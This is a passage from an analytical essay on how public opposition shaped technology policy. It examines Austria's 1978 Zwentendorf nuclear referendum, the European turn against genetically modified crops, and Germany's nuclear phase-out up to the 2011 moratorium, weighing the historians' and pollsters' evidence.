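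The movement may have grown anyway, since the protests in Linz and Wyhl came first. But radio coverage is consistent with the campaign having helped it. The Mediathek, Austria's audiovisual archive, found only occasional radio news items on Austrian nuclear power until 1976, then a steady rise to a peak around the referendum. If the campaign did help the movement, a government that wants to introduce a technology quietly has little to gain from organising a debate about it.

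In January 1978, a communist group discovered the government's plan to deliver the reactor's fuel in secret. Helicopters flew the fuel in on 18 January amid strong protests. Many people concluded that the government had already made up its mind, and Natter thinks this strengthened the case of those who said parliament's vote would be a formality. By then the movement had shifted its demonstrations from Zwentendorf to the chancellery and parliament, and at the third big one, protesters called for a referendum.

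### Why the People's Party left and Kreisky called a vote

At first the Social Democrats wanted all three parties in parliament to approve the start-up. The small Freedom Party was critical of nuclear power, so from the mid-1970s the Social Democrats sought only the People's Party's approval. They had a majority of three seats and could have passed the bill without it, but then they alone would have been blamed for any leak or cost overrun in a project that the People's Party had started.

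The People's Party wanted them to do that. Its industrial wing demanded active support for the plant, but Josef Taus, the party's leader, saw an opportunity to win back the chancellorship. In Sweden in 1976, the centre-right opposition had made nuclear power a central election issue and taken office. In the summer of 1978 Taus let a summit with Kreisky collapse and united his party behind a position Bayer sums up as "yes, but". The party still supported nuclear energy in principle, but it put safety first and now considered the safety questions unresolved. Haus der Geschichte Österreich dates the change to 1977, so it was probably gradual.

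In *Austria*, a chapter on the country's nuclear policy since the 1950s, Müller argues that the parties changed position several times in response to public opinion, giving up policies they preferred in return for votes or office. This is consistent with 1978, even though polls that year still pointed to a comfortable majority for the plant. A party looking for votes cares less about the majority than about people who might change their vote over the issue, and most of those were probably opponents. The party's "Yes, but" position let it court them without quite losing its industrialists.

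Kreisky first tried to win over individual People's Party deputies, according to hdgö's *1974–1978*, and failed. The anti-nuclear movement and his own party's youth organisation had already proposed a referendum, and the Federation of Austrian Industries, which wanted the plant, had taken up the idea. Kreisky had resisted it, but a referendum would now spare his party from acting alone and keep the reactor out of the 1979 election. The polls gave him another strong reason to hold one, since, according to Natter, they indicated a safe majority for starting the plant.

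### The vote of 5 November

The opponents entered the campaign with two national organisations. The left mostly stayed in the IÖAG, while more conservative opponents joined a new group, No to Zwentendorf, led by the geologist Alexander Tollmann. The tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* sided with the opponents. According to PLAGE's *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, written by an activist of the time, the strongest argument for the plant was that Austria could not waste the money it had spent. Press puts the spending at $425 million. Samuelson had rejected this argument in the case of the SST, but it was more powerful here because the money had already bought a working reactor.

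The People's Party told its supporters to vote according to their conscience, though Taus openly favoured a No. Voters rejected the plant by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, on a turnout of 64.1%. The result would have been reversed if 14,735 No voters, fewer than one in 200 of those who voted, had voted Yes. The table is calculated from the interior ministry's figures by province, which Bayer reproduces and which differ slightly from those given here.

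| Province | Yes (%) | No (%) | No lead (votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vorarlberg | 15.6 | 84.4 | 87,317 |
| Tyrol | 34.2 | 65.8 | 49,446 |
| Salzburg | 43.3 | 56.7 | 22,371 |
| Upper Austria | 47.2 | 52.8 | 29,291 |
| Lower Austria | 50.9 | 49.1 | −11,508 |
| Styria | 52.8 | 47.2 | −25,279 |
| Carinthia | 54.1 | 45.9 | −17,771 |
| Vienna | 55.4 | 44.6 | −79,429 |
| Burgenland | 59.8 | 40.2 | −24,370 |
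| Austria | 49.5 | 50.5 | 30,068 |

The west voted against the plant, and the east and south voted for it. Vorarlberg cast only 4% of the votes, but No's lead there was almost three times its national lead. Without Vorarlberg, the Yes side would have won by about 57,000 votes.

### Fear, party loyalty and the chancellor's hint

A 1979 polling analysis cited by Bayer found that local support for the plant was higher in industrial centres than in farming regions, and that it rose with distance from nuclear sites in Austria or abroad. Fear of a nearby reactor explains the provincial results poorly, even though it would fit the distance pattern and people had heard a great deal about radiation and waste by 1978. Vienna, just downstream of Zwentendorf, voted clearly for the plant, and Lower Austria, where it stands, narrowly supported it too. The results in the west make more sense if people feared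 what they had spent years protesting against or reading about in the newspaper. Distance from a reactor may have mattered mainly because protest movements grew up near planned reactors.

The evidence on party loyalty is better but fits two explanations. Bayer thinks the People's Party's failure to urge its supporters to vote for the plant probably decided the result. He argues that, without a party line, most people in the party who favoured nuclear power had nothing to prompt them to vote, and many voters in places the party dominated did stay at home. This is plausible, but district figures don't show which residents abstained. In a People's Party village with low turnout, the abstainers could have been Social Democrats who disliked the reactor but didn't want to vote against Kreisky.

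A survey suggests that there were many such people. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* reports further results from the poll of 1,500 Austrians in the summer of 1980. Among those who were certain to vote in a second referendum, 51.4% wanted to start the plant. Among the 36% who might not vote or definitely would not, 64% were against it. The polling institute explained that most of the opponents who planned to abstain were Social Democrats who would rather stay at home than go against the party line. (The percentages don't quite add up. They imply that 54% of all respondents opposed the plant, while the reported total is 52.5%.)

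Respondents were answering a hypothetical question nearly two years after the vote, and the group that published the results had campaigned against the plant. But the survey does at least have data on individuals. If Social Democrats behaved the same way in 1978, party loyalty took votes from both the No side and the Yes side, and it isn't obvious which lost more.

Kreisky's hint that he might resign is the most famous explanation for the result, and probably the weakest. Shortly before the vote he told reporters that he did not want to say he would "definitely not resign" or that a defeat "would leave me unaffected". According to hdgö, members of the People's Party then became particularly active against the plant. But Bayer writes that Kreisky made the remark because the polls were already weakening and he hoped to bring out Social Democratic voters, so it can't have caused that earlier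 decline.

The hint may have moved some votes each way, and the margin was so small that nobody can rule out that it decided the result. But it is famous partly for political reasons. Two days after the referendum, People's Party deputies accused Kreisky in parliament of having turned a factual question into a party matter. The story was useful to them because their own party had done much the same. It was later useful to supporters of nuclear power, who wanted a second vote.

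In *The Austrian nuclear power referendum*, a study for the polling company GfK, Gehmacher and Plasser (1980) traced opinion before the vote. They called the outcome a surprise for the political world and discussed methodological problems in polling on the issue. The governing party, the unions and the employers had all lost together, which Pelinka, writing in the journal *Electoral Studies*, saw as a sign that voters had become less predictable.

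Bayer disagrees, and points out that the two big parties still took 92.9% of the vote in the 1979 election. Both could be right. People who would never desert their party in an election could vote against it in a referendum at almost no risk, because the government would stay in office either way.

### Did the parties or the movement do it?

Bayer sees as a myth the story Austrians often tell about Zwentendorf, in which a popular movement defeated the reactor and thereby made the country permanently anti-nuclear. To test it, he searched the minutes of the National Council, the lower house, for every contribution on nuclear power between the referendum and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and compared how the parties' positions changed.

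Bayer found no anti-nuclear consensus in those years. Parliament passed the ban unanimously, but within a few years leading Social Democrats and part of the People's Party were looking for a way around it. Some of them cited foreign reactors as proof that the technology was safe, though the movement had used those reactors as a warning. Polls also moved in favour of the plant. The movement had largely dissolved after winning, and Bayer found no sign that it influenced these debates. The plant stayed shut because the two big parties could not agree on terms for opening it. Within days of the Chernobyl accident, leading politicians of both parties declared the project finished. On Bayer's account, the consensus came from party leaders, and the parties wrote the heroic history afterwards.

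Relying on parliamentary minutes favours this conclusion somewhat, because the speakers are always politicians, and a deputy who privately feared new marches might not have said so. But the argument also rests on the swing in public opinion back towards the reactor within a few years, which would not have happened if the movement had permanently converted the public. Bayer is very probably right about the consensus after 1986.

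He is less convincing when he extends the argument to the referendum. He grants that the movement put nuclear power on the political agenda and made it prominent enough to break the agreement between the parties. But he thinks the parties broke it for their own reasons, and that the positions of political elites, rather than the activists' campaigning, decided the late swing in opinion. If so, the swing should have been strongest where the parties' message was strongest, and there is no obvious reason why Vorarlberg should stand out.

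Vorarlberg and Tyrol are neighbouring, conservative provinces, and their voters heard the same national leaders. Yet 75% of Vorarlberg's electorate cast a valid vote, compared with only 44% of Tyrol's, and Vorarlberg's majority against the plant was far larger. Bayer attributes Vorarlberg's result to the protests against Rüthi and to the province's newspaper. If Vorarlberg's voters had split in the same proportions as Tyrol's, the Yes side would have won nationally by about 17,000 votes. The comparison is rough, since the two provinces surely differed in other ways, but it suggests that a few years of protest in one small province were enough to change the national result.

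The parties' quarrel was just as necessary. If Taus had kept his party behind the plant, parliament would have approved it without a referendum. But Taus could make trouble for Kreisky over the reactor only because so many people already cared about it. In 1971, when few did, both parties had agreed to build it. Without the movement, they would very probably have agreed to switch it on.

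## How European shops and governments turned against genetically modified crops

European shops and governments rejected genetically modified (GM) crops through several small decisions, rather than through votes like those won by opponents of the American supersonic airliner and the Austrian reactor. Between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and several countries banned crops that the European Union (EU) had already approved. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until 2004.

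The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material people have altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". The crops in this dispute carried one or a few added genes, some from bacteria.

### Refusal by buyers

In **refusal by buyers**, a legal product never reaches the public because the few firms that would have to buy it first decline to. For genetically modified crops in Europe, those firms were supermarket chains and large food manufacturers.

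A consumer boycott is much harder to keep going than a supermarket's refusal to stock a product. In a boycott, thousands of people have to recognise the product, remember why they object to it and avoid it every week, while everyone else goes on buying it. When a supermarket refuses a product, even shoppers who would have eaten it have to go without. A legal ban has the same effect, but a government has to justify it and companies or foreign governments can challenge it, whereas a soya exporter can't sue a shop for buying a different oil.

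Shops may also refuse a product that most of their customers don't mind. Suppose a chain has a million customers who each spend £40 a week. Three per cent of them would move to a rival to avoid GM soya, and nobody would move to get it. If the chain keeps the soya, it loses £1.2 million in sales a week, or £300,000 in profit if it earns 25p on each pound. If ordinary soya would cost it an extra £50,000 a week, it will switch, even though 97% of its customers would have stayed either way. The result could easily be different for a GM food that some people wanted enough to change shops for.

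Opposition can therefore be salient before anyone acts on it, as long as the shops believe that people will.

Refusing GM soya cost little because ordinary soya was easy to find. Only about 2% of the American soya harvest was GM in 1996. When American farmers switched to GM seed over the next few years, buyers could turn to Brazil. According to *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), Brazil seemed to avoid GM crops more to protect its exports than because of strong opposition at home.

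GM and conventional soya were hard to tell apart because American exporters mixed them. EU rules of 1997 and 1998 required manufacturers to label food in which tests could detect GM soya or maize. Shops then had to either put a word that worried people on the packet or change the recipe. Hardly any labelled food ever went on sale. In a 2001 survey that Bonny reports, 95% of Europeans wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, but by then shops sold very little of it.

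### Savings for farmers, little for shoppers

The conflict started with two products, soya from the American company Monsanto and maize from the Swiss company Novartis. Monsanto's soya could survive Roundup, a weedkiller the company also sold, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. *The status and prospects for genetically modified crops in Europe* (Franks, 1999) lists the sources of the soya's added genetic material as a bacterium, a petunia and a virus that infects cauliflowers. Novartis's maize produced a toxin that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that eats the stalks. It was known as Bt maize, after the bacterium that supplied its gene.

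Both crops mainly cut farmers' costs. Soya was in more than half of all processed foods, usually as an oil or an additive, and shoppers could not taste the difference. Products that shoppers might have noticed were due later. Monsanto's launch schedule for the United States, which Franks reproduces, listed high-sugar tomatoes for 2000 and high-sugar strawberries for later.

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. People who could already buy food from all over the world wondered why they needed GM foods. Europeans were much more tolerant of GM bacteria that make medicines such as insulin. In 1999, among people with a settled view, 47% supported these medicines despite thinking them risky and 13% opposed them, while 53% opposed GM food.

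The lack of benefits can't be the whole explanation, though. The same survey also asked about GM crops, which it described as resistant to insects, and about GM foods, which it described as higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste. The foods, as described, offered shoppers something, yet 53% of respondents opposed them, compared with 34% for the crops. People seem to have minded GM technology more when they pictured themselves eating the product.

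European shoppers did not always avoid GM food. Two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, had stocked a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes since 1996, and it sold well. The purée was good value, although Europeans told interviewers in 2005 that a lower price was not a convincing reason to buy GM food. Bonny warns that what people say can differ from what they do, and the purée's sales suggest that people may be more willing to buy GM food than they say.

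### From mad cow disease to the supermarket shelf

In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate beef. The government had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. France had scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. Bonny argues that these events convinced people that companies and officials sometimes ignore health risks to protect economic or political interests.

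The first American shipments containing GM soya arrived that autumn. The EU had approved the soya for import, but EuroCommerce, the retailers' trade association, wanted American exporters to keep it separate. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soybeans unless the supplier could guarantee that none were GM. Greenpeace campaigned to stop the soya from entering Britain through Liverpool. So large buyers objected within weeks of the first deliveries, long before most shoppers could have changed what they bought.

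In December 1996 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the Novartis maize. Austria banned it in February 1997, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a post by Global Farmer Network, a farmers' group that favours GM crops. Luxembourg banned it too, and in April the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend its approval. The directive let a country provisionally restrict an approved product if it had justifiable reasons to think the product dangerous. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg eventually used such "safeguard" bans, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

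France changed its policy on the maize several times. According to Franks, it first refused to license the crop for planting, then licensed it in November 1997 and entered it on the national seed register in February 1998. People expected French farmers to plant 15,000 hectares that year, but they planted about 1,000, mainly because nobody knew what the labelling rules would be. Many farmers had evidently decided not to buy seed for a crop they might be unable to sell. In the autumn, after a legal challenge to the register entry, France temporarily banned the crop again.

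In Britain the shops moved first. Iceland, a frozen-food chain whose chief executive was a member of Greenpeace, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Other supermarkets followed by 1999, and Gaskell writes that they did so more to protect their competitive position than out of concern about safety. Monsanto had meanwhile spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France to win public support. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it, though the advertisements may not have caused the rise.

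The British government liked the technology, and Prime Minister Tony Blair worried that Europe would lose the industry. Even so, in October 1998 his government and the biotechnology companies agreed on a voluntary moratorium. The companies would introduce no insect-resistant crops for three years and no weedkiller-resistant crops for one year.

### What Europeans told interviewers

The main evidence on public opinion comes from Eurobarometer, a series of surveys funded by the European Commission. In 1999 interviewers asked about 16,000 people in the 15 member states whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The researchers counted people as opponents only if they thought it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters answered yes to those three, whether or not they thought it risky.

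The researchers then calculated percentages only among people who fitted one of these patterns, whom they called the "decided public". The table shows opponents as a percentage of that group, calculated from the levels of support in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
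| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 55 | 58 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 | 70 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |

The rises in Greece, France and Britain between 1996 and 1999 are far too large to be due to chance. Each national figure is based on around 450 decided people and has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the small Dutch and Austrian changes could be due to chance. The figures leave out about half of all respondents, so they don't show that 65% of all French people opposed GM food in 1999.

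Across the EU, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public, but only from 20% to 24% of all respondents. The biggest change was in support, which fell from 32% to 21% of all respondents. Many former supporters became unsure or gave mixed answers rather than becoming opponents. This was still bad for supermarkets, because they had lost many of the customers who might have defended the product.

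Surveys that asked different questions found different levels of opposition. At about the time of the Liverpool campaign, MORI, a polling company, interviewed nearly 5,000 people in six countries for Greenpeace. The Independent reported that 59% opposed the development of GM food, including 51% in Britain. Eurobarometer's figure for British opponents in 1996 was only 33%, but it counted people as opponents only if they called GM food useless, risky and immoral, which MORI did not require. In the 2001 Eurobarometer survey, 71% of Europeans agreed with the plain statement "I do not want this type of food". All these surveys found widespread reluctance, but their figures varied enough that a politician could have found one to support almost any policy.

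### How a minority of governments stopped approvals

The 1990 directive set up a long approval procedure, which Franks also describes:

1. A company sends a dossier with a risk assessment to the authority of one member state, which it can choose.
2. Within 90 days, that authority either rejects the application or forwards it to the Commission with a favourable opinion.
3. The Commission passes the dossier to the other states, which have 60 days to object and must give reasons. If nobody objects, the first state consents in writing, and the company can sell the product throughout the EU.
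4. If a state objects and the authorities cannot agree, a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's proposal. Approval takes a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes.
5. Without that majority, the proposal goes to the Council, where government ministers vote under the same rule.
6. If the Council fails to act within three months, the Commission puts its own proposal into effect.
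7. The first state then gives its written consent.

Farmers could plant a crop only after it had also gone through national trials and onto the seed registers.

At a Council meeting in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have all new authorisations of GM products suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain, which they urged the Commission to draft without delay. Seven other states (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) made a milder declaration, saying they intended not to authorise any GM product until it was shown to do no harm to health or the environment. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration. *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document of the Danish parliament's European affairs committee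 (Europaudvalget), reproduces both.

*Genetically Modified Organisms Regime*, a law article, describes the objectors as a minority that could block any vote, and the vote counts support this. A qualified majority was 62 of the member states' 87 votes, so 26 votes were enough to prevent one. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30.

But even when the ministers could not reach a majority, the sixth step allowed the Commission to approve the crop, as it had done with the Novartis maize. The five governments could therefore stop approvals only if the Commission chose not to use this power, or if the first state refused to give its written consent at the end. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel attributed the blockage to acts and omissions by the five states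 "and/or" the Commission. The Commission could have overruled the five states, but it would have had to do so for each crop, against governments that had publicly promised to resist and had the public on their side.

The result was a de facto moratorium, which *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes as a political decision to approve nothing until stricter rules were in place. It began in October 1998, counting from the last approvals, or in June 1999, counting from the declarations. WTO (2006) gives its end as August 2003, but that is only when the WTO set up the panel. Approvals resumed in 2004, when the Commission authorised two varieties of GM maize. The objectors did not lose a vote, because the Commission decides if ministers fail to reach a qualified majority for or against (*Commission rejects Greens' criticism of 'undemocratic' GM authorisations*, Times Higher Education,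 2004).

Research shrank as well. The directive required satisfactory field tests before a company could apply to sell a GM crop, so the number of trials roughly indicates how many crops might reach the market some years later. Britain alone had licensed 267 trials by September 1997, but the number of new trials across the EU fell steeply after 1998. GMWatch's *Most EU citizens skeptical about food related biotechnology* (2003), a reposted news agency report on the 2002 Eurobarometer survey, attributes a sharp fall in biotechnology research to public scepticism, legal uncertainty and doubts about future markets. A company deciding whether to pay for a trial had to consider all three together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

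### Distrust, campaigns, regulation and trade

Many people blame mad cow disease for Europe's opposition to GM crops, and the timing fits well. Gaskell's focus groups also support this explanation. When British supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, participants took it as proof that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

But distrust doesn't explain the differences between countries well. Britain was at the centre of the mad cow crisis, yet in 1996 it had fewer opponents of GM food than France, Germany or Italy. Opposition rose most steeply in Greece, which had no mad cow epidemic of its own. If Europeans had lost trust in scientists and regulators generally, they should also have turned against GM medicines, but opponents of those rose only from 9% to 13% of the decided public. Gaskell and colleagues found that by 2005 trust in industry and its scientists had recovered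 substantially, while British opposition to GM food was almost the same as in 1999. The food scandals probably made people receptive to warnings about GM food, but they don't explain why the opposition lasted.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro emphasise the campaigners' choice to target supermarkets. They compared the movements in Britain and the United States, and argued that activists succeed when an industry's structure makes it vulnerable to pressure. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, much of it under their own brands, and competed on their reputation for quality. A scandal about an ingredient would so damage the supermarket itself, and once one chain promised to remove GM ingredients, its rivals looked bad for keeping them.

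This fits the way British supermarkets followed one another. It also fits Greece, where Gaskell thinks an intensive national campaign that included supermarket boycotts may explain the fall in support. And it helps explain why Americans went on eating GM food despite similar campaigns. But the activists may have succeeded partly because the public was already willing to listen, and public opposition can itself make a campaign more energetic. Bonny notes that the issue rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, and that groups put more resources into it because it was so fruitful.

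The American political scientist David Vogel sees Europe's opposition to GM crops as part of a much wider change. Until the mid-1980s, the United States usually regulated risks to health and the environment more strictly than Europe did. After that, Europe was often stricter. In 1989, for example, the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which Americans continued to eat. Vogel likens European politics in the 1990s to American politics in the 1970s, when politicians competed to protect an anxious public that distrusted both industry and government.

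Vogel's account, unlike the others, explains why the EU had a special approval procedure for GM organisms in 1990, years before most people had heard of them. The United States had decided to rely on its existing laws. The EU procedure gave opponents several points at which to object. But the EU also used it to approve about nine GM crops before October 1998, so strict regulation alone did not stop the crops. Vogel's account is better at explaining why European governments were able to respond to public alarm than why the alarm came when it did.

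Few Europeans seem to have gained much from the turn against GM crops, though many Americans suspected protectionism. American maize did fall from 86% of Europe's maize imports in 1995 to 12% in 1999, a loss of about $200 million a year. But Europe grew only a small part of the soya it used, so its farmers had little soya production to protect and needed imports to feed their animals, which went on eating GM soya throughout. France's main farmers' union and its seed industry had supported Bt maize. Monsanto lost the European market, but so did Novartis and other European biotechnology companies, for which it was the home market. A subtler argument is that European farmers had less to gain from GM seed than their American competitors, and so had little reason to fight for it. That could explain why farmers did so little to defend the crops, but not why shops and governments turned against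 them.

### What moved the shops and what moved the governments

The effect of public opposition is easier to establish for the shops. Organised opposition came first, with the Liverpool campaign in 1996, two years before the supermarket Iceland's announcement. By Gaskell's account, the supermarkets responded to the opposition because they feared losing customers to one another. Without it they would almost certainly have kept GM soya, since it is hard to see what else would have made them pay more for an ingredient that shoppers could not taste.

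It is less clear how much of the public the shops were responding to. The surveys can't show whether opinion turned before the shops acted, because one took place in 1996 and the next in November 1999 (date from Allum, Bauer and colleagues, *Biotechnology and the European public*), when British chains had already withdrawn the ingredients. The focus groups suggest that the withdrawal may have caused some of the rise in opposition. By 2002 British opposition had fallen back to 37%, close to its 1996 level, but the supermarkets did not bring GM ingredients back. A chain that did so would have faced protests from campaigners and gained hardly any new customers.

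The governments, at least, stated their motives in writing. In June 1999, the five that demanded a suspension wrote of the "need to restore public and market confidence", and the seven that signed a milder declaration wrote of "increasing public concern". Surveys give some reason to believe that they meant it. In 1999, opponents made up on average 66% of people who had made up their minds in the five countries, compared with 46% in the seven. Opposition had also risen since 1996, by an average of 19 percentage points in the five and 8 in the seven. Austria is an exception, since 70% were opposed there and it signed the milder declaration, although it had already banned the Novartis maize on its own.

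Governments and shops acted partly independently. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients while their government supported the technology, and Austria imposed its ban more than a year before the supermarket chain Iceland made its announcement. But each probably made the other's decision easier. Blocking a crop does little further damage to the industry if no supermarket will stock it, and a supermarket looks less timid when a dozen governments share its doubts.

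Some governments would have objected to GM crops even without much public pressure. In the mid-1990s, Denmark and Austria opposed a British company's GM oilseed rape, citing their own research on how it might contaminate other crops. But they had only seven votes between them, and a qualified majority supported the application in February 1995. Such objections were a nuisance to the industry but could not have stopped approvals on their own.

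The five could do so in 1999 only because they included both France and Italy. Losing either country's 10 votes would have left them with 20, six too few. In the mid-1990s the French government had been one of the strongest supporters of GM crops in Europe. By June 1999 French opposition had grown, a court case had stopped the maize, and the environment minister was Dominique Voynet, a Green. Italy's environment minister was also a Green. Both ministers would probably have wanted a moratorium whatever the polls showed, and few people had voted for their parties because of maize. But they needed the agreement of larger coalition partners, who cared less about the issue and had more votes to lose. Without the public's hostility, those partners would probably have tightened the rules and let approvals continue in the meantime.

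## How Germany came to close its working reactors

Germany closed nuclear reactors that had supplied electricity for decades, whereas Austria only had to leave a new one switched off. German opponents of nuclear power had been organising for about forty years by the time of the final decision in 2011, which people often attribute to the accident at Fukushima in Japan less than four months earlier. These opponents had founded a party that first entered the national parliament in 1983, and parliament had already passed a phase-out law in 2002.

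| Date | What had happened | Reactors still licensed to run | Share of electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Government and power companies agree on a phase-out | 19 | 30.7% (1999) |
| Autumn 2010 | A new government extends the reactors' lives | 17 | 22.4% (2010) |
| Summer 2011 | Parliament closes eight reactors and sets dates for the rest | 9 | About 18% (2011) |
| Early 2021 | Three more have closed on schedule | 6 | 13.3% (2021) |
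| Early 2022 | Another three have closed | 3 | About 6% (2022) |
| 15 April 2023 | The last three close | 0 | None |

Nuclear power's share in Germany peaked in 1999, according to *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013).

### Opponents with a party of their own

An **electoral threat** is public opposition represented by a party that can take seats from the government. Ministers can keep their jobs despite marches, lawsuits and polls against a technology, but their parties lose votes when supporters switch to a rival.

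The effect of public opposition depends most on which party the opponents vote for. Suppose a government holds 52 of 100 seats, and 45% of the public dislikes its plan to build dams. Nearly all of these people vote for other parties, so the government can ignore them. Then a dam bursts abroad, and one in ten of the government's own voters decides to switch to a party that opposes dams. Public opposition has risen only from 45% to about 50%, but the government would lose five seats and its majority.

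A party also lasts longer than a protest. It can introduce the same bill for years and may eventually join a government and pass it. The Austrian movement of 1978 had no party of its own and depended on the People's Party seeing an advantage in making trouble for Kreisky.

### The farmers at Wyhl

The authorities chose Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people on the Rhine in Baden-Württemberg, as the site for a nuclear plant. With four reactors of 1,300 megawatts each, it would have been the largest nuclear plant in the world, according to a text from the time in *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)*, published by German History in Documents and Images.

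On the morning of 18 February 1975, about 300 local people walked onto the building site and stopped the machines. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, many of them conservative, and they worried about their vineyards as well as radiation. In *The New Watch on the Rhine* (2013), on the Environment & Society Portal, the historian Stephen Milder explains that people on both sides of the Rhine had been protesting against reactors for four years by then. They had also practised by holding a week-long "trial-squat" at a Swiss site and occupying a lead works in Alsace.

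According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, 20,000 to 30,000 people gathered at Wyhl that February. The occupiers ran a "popular university" with more than sixty courses and discussions, and invited supporters of nuclear power to them as well. The occupation lasted nine months according to Winter, or ten according to the database.

The occupation held up the work, but the reactor's opponents still had to keep the state from letting it resume. They lost in court. A Freiburg court ruled that the reactor vessel needed an extra concrete shell in case it burst, but higher courts overturned the ruling as excessive, the last of them in 1985. The project failed anyway because German authorities licensed reactors in stages, with separate permits for steps such as the site, the building and the operation. This gave opponents several decisions to influence instead of one. Winter writes that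 the state government refused to issue any more permits for Wyhl because the protests continued.

Other groups found the Wyhl protest hard to copy because they had not spent years building alliances with local people, and the police had learned to guard building sites. Protesters who tried to occupy the sites at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, ended up in battles with the police. About 50,000 people rallied against Brokdorf in 1981, but both reactors opened in the 1980s and ran until the end of 2021.

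### From the Greens' first bill to the 2002 law

The Greens grew largely out of this movement. They entered the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in 1983, and the next year they introduced a bill to close every nuclear installation in the country immediately. The other parties, which had all supported nuclear power since the 1950s, voted it down.

That agreement ended after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when the Social Democrats decided to give up nuclear power. Competition with the Greens for many of the same voters had probably made the decision easier. The Social Democrats introduced their own phase-out bill in December 1986 and again in February 1987, but the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats rejected it.

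Opponents could now work through the state governments, which licensed reactors. States run by the Social Democrats, sometimes with the Greens, demanded so much paperwork from reactor owners that permits took far longer. The federal environment minister ordered the states to move faster, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he was entitled to. But he could not save a finished plant at Kalkar, a "fast breeder" designed to run on plutonium, because North Rhine-Westphalia refused it an operating licence.

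Closing a plant did not always reduce the amount of nuclear power. The courts struck down several permits for the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, partly because the authorities had disregarded the danger of earthquakes. The plant was already running, so its owner threatened to claim compensation from the state that had issued the permits. In a settlement, the owner gave up the reactor and the claim in return for being allowed to produce the lost electricity at its other nuclear plants, which therefore ran for longer.

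In 1998 the Social Democrats and Greens formed a national government and promised a "comprehensive and irreversible" exit. They negotiated it with the four companies that owned the reactors, reached an agreement in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. A company could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. Two small, old reactors closed in 2003 and 2005.

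Germany finished its last commercial reactor in 1989, so a 32-year life would have ended in about 2021. The date was approximate because an idle reactor used up none of its allowance. It matters for judging what Fukushima changed, since the 2011 law set the final closures for 2022.

### An unpopular extension

Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005. Her coalition with the Social Democrats kept the phase-out. In 2009 she formed a new government with the Free Democrats, a small pro-business party. The new government planned to keep the reactors running longer, calling nuclear power a "bridge technology" that the country would need until renewable energy could replace it.

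In an August 2010 poll, 62% of Germans favoured a complete phase-out of nuclear power (cited in Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014, *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*). The government still made a new agreement with the power companies in September to extend the reactors' lives, and the extension became law by the end of the year. The seven reactors built before 1980 got about eight more years each and the ten newer ones got 14, for a total of 196 extra reactor-years. In return, the companies had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel, which was supposed to help fund renewable energy.

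The government could ignore 62% of the public because few of its own voters were among the strong opponents. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used surveys that asked people to place themselves on a scale from −5 (close all reactors immediately) to +5 (build more). The average in mid-2010 was about −1, but supporters of the two governing parties were on the positive side. Most people who wanted a phase-out were unlikely to vote for Merkel anyway.

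The government did not lift the ban on new reactors, however. From 2002 on, no German government planned to keep using nuclear power indefinitely, and the parties were arguing about when it would end.

### From the moratorium to the vote

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply and emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Without cooling, three of its reactors melted down. On 14 March the German government announced a three-month moratorium on operating the country's oldest reactors while it checked the safety of all 17. Seven had to shut down, and an eighth, Krümmel, already out of service with technical problems, had to stay off.

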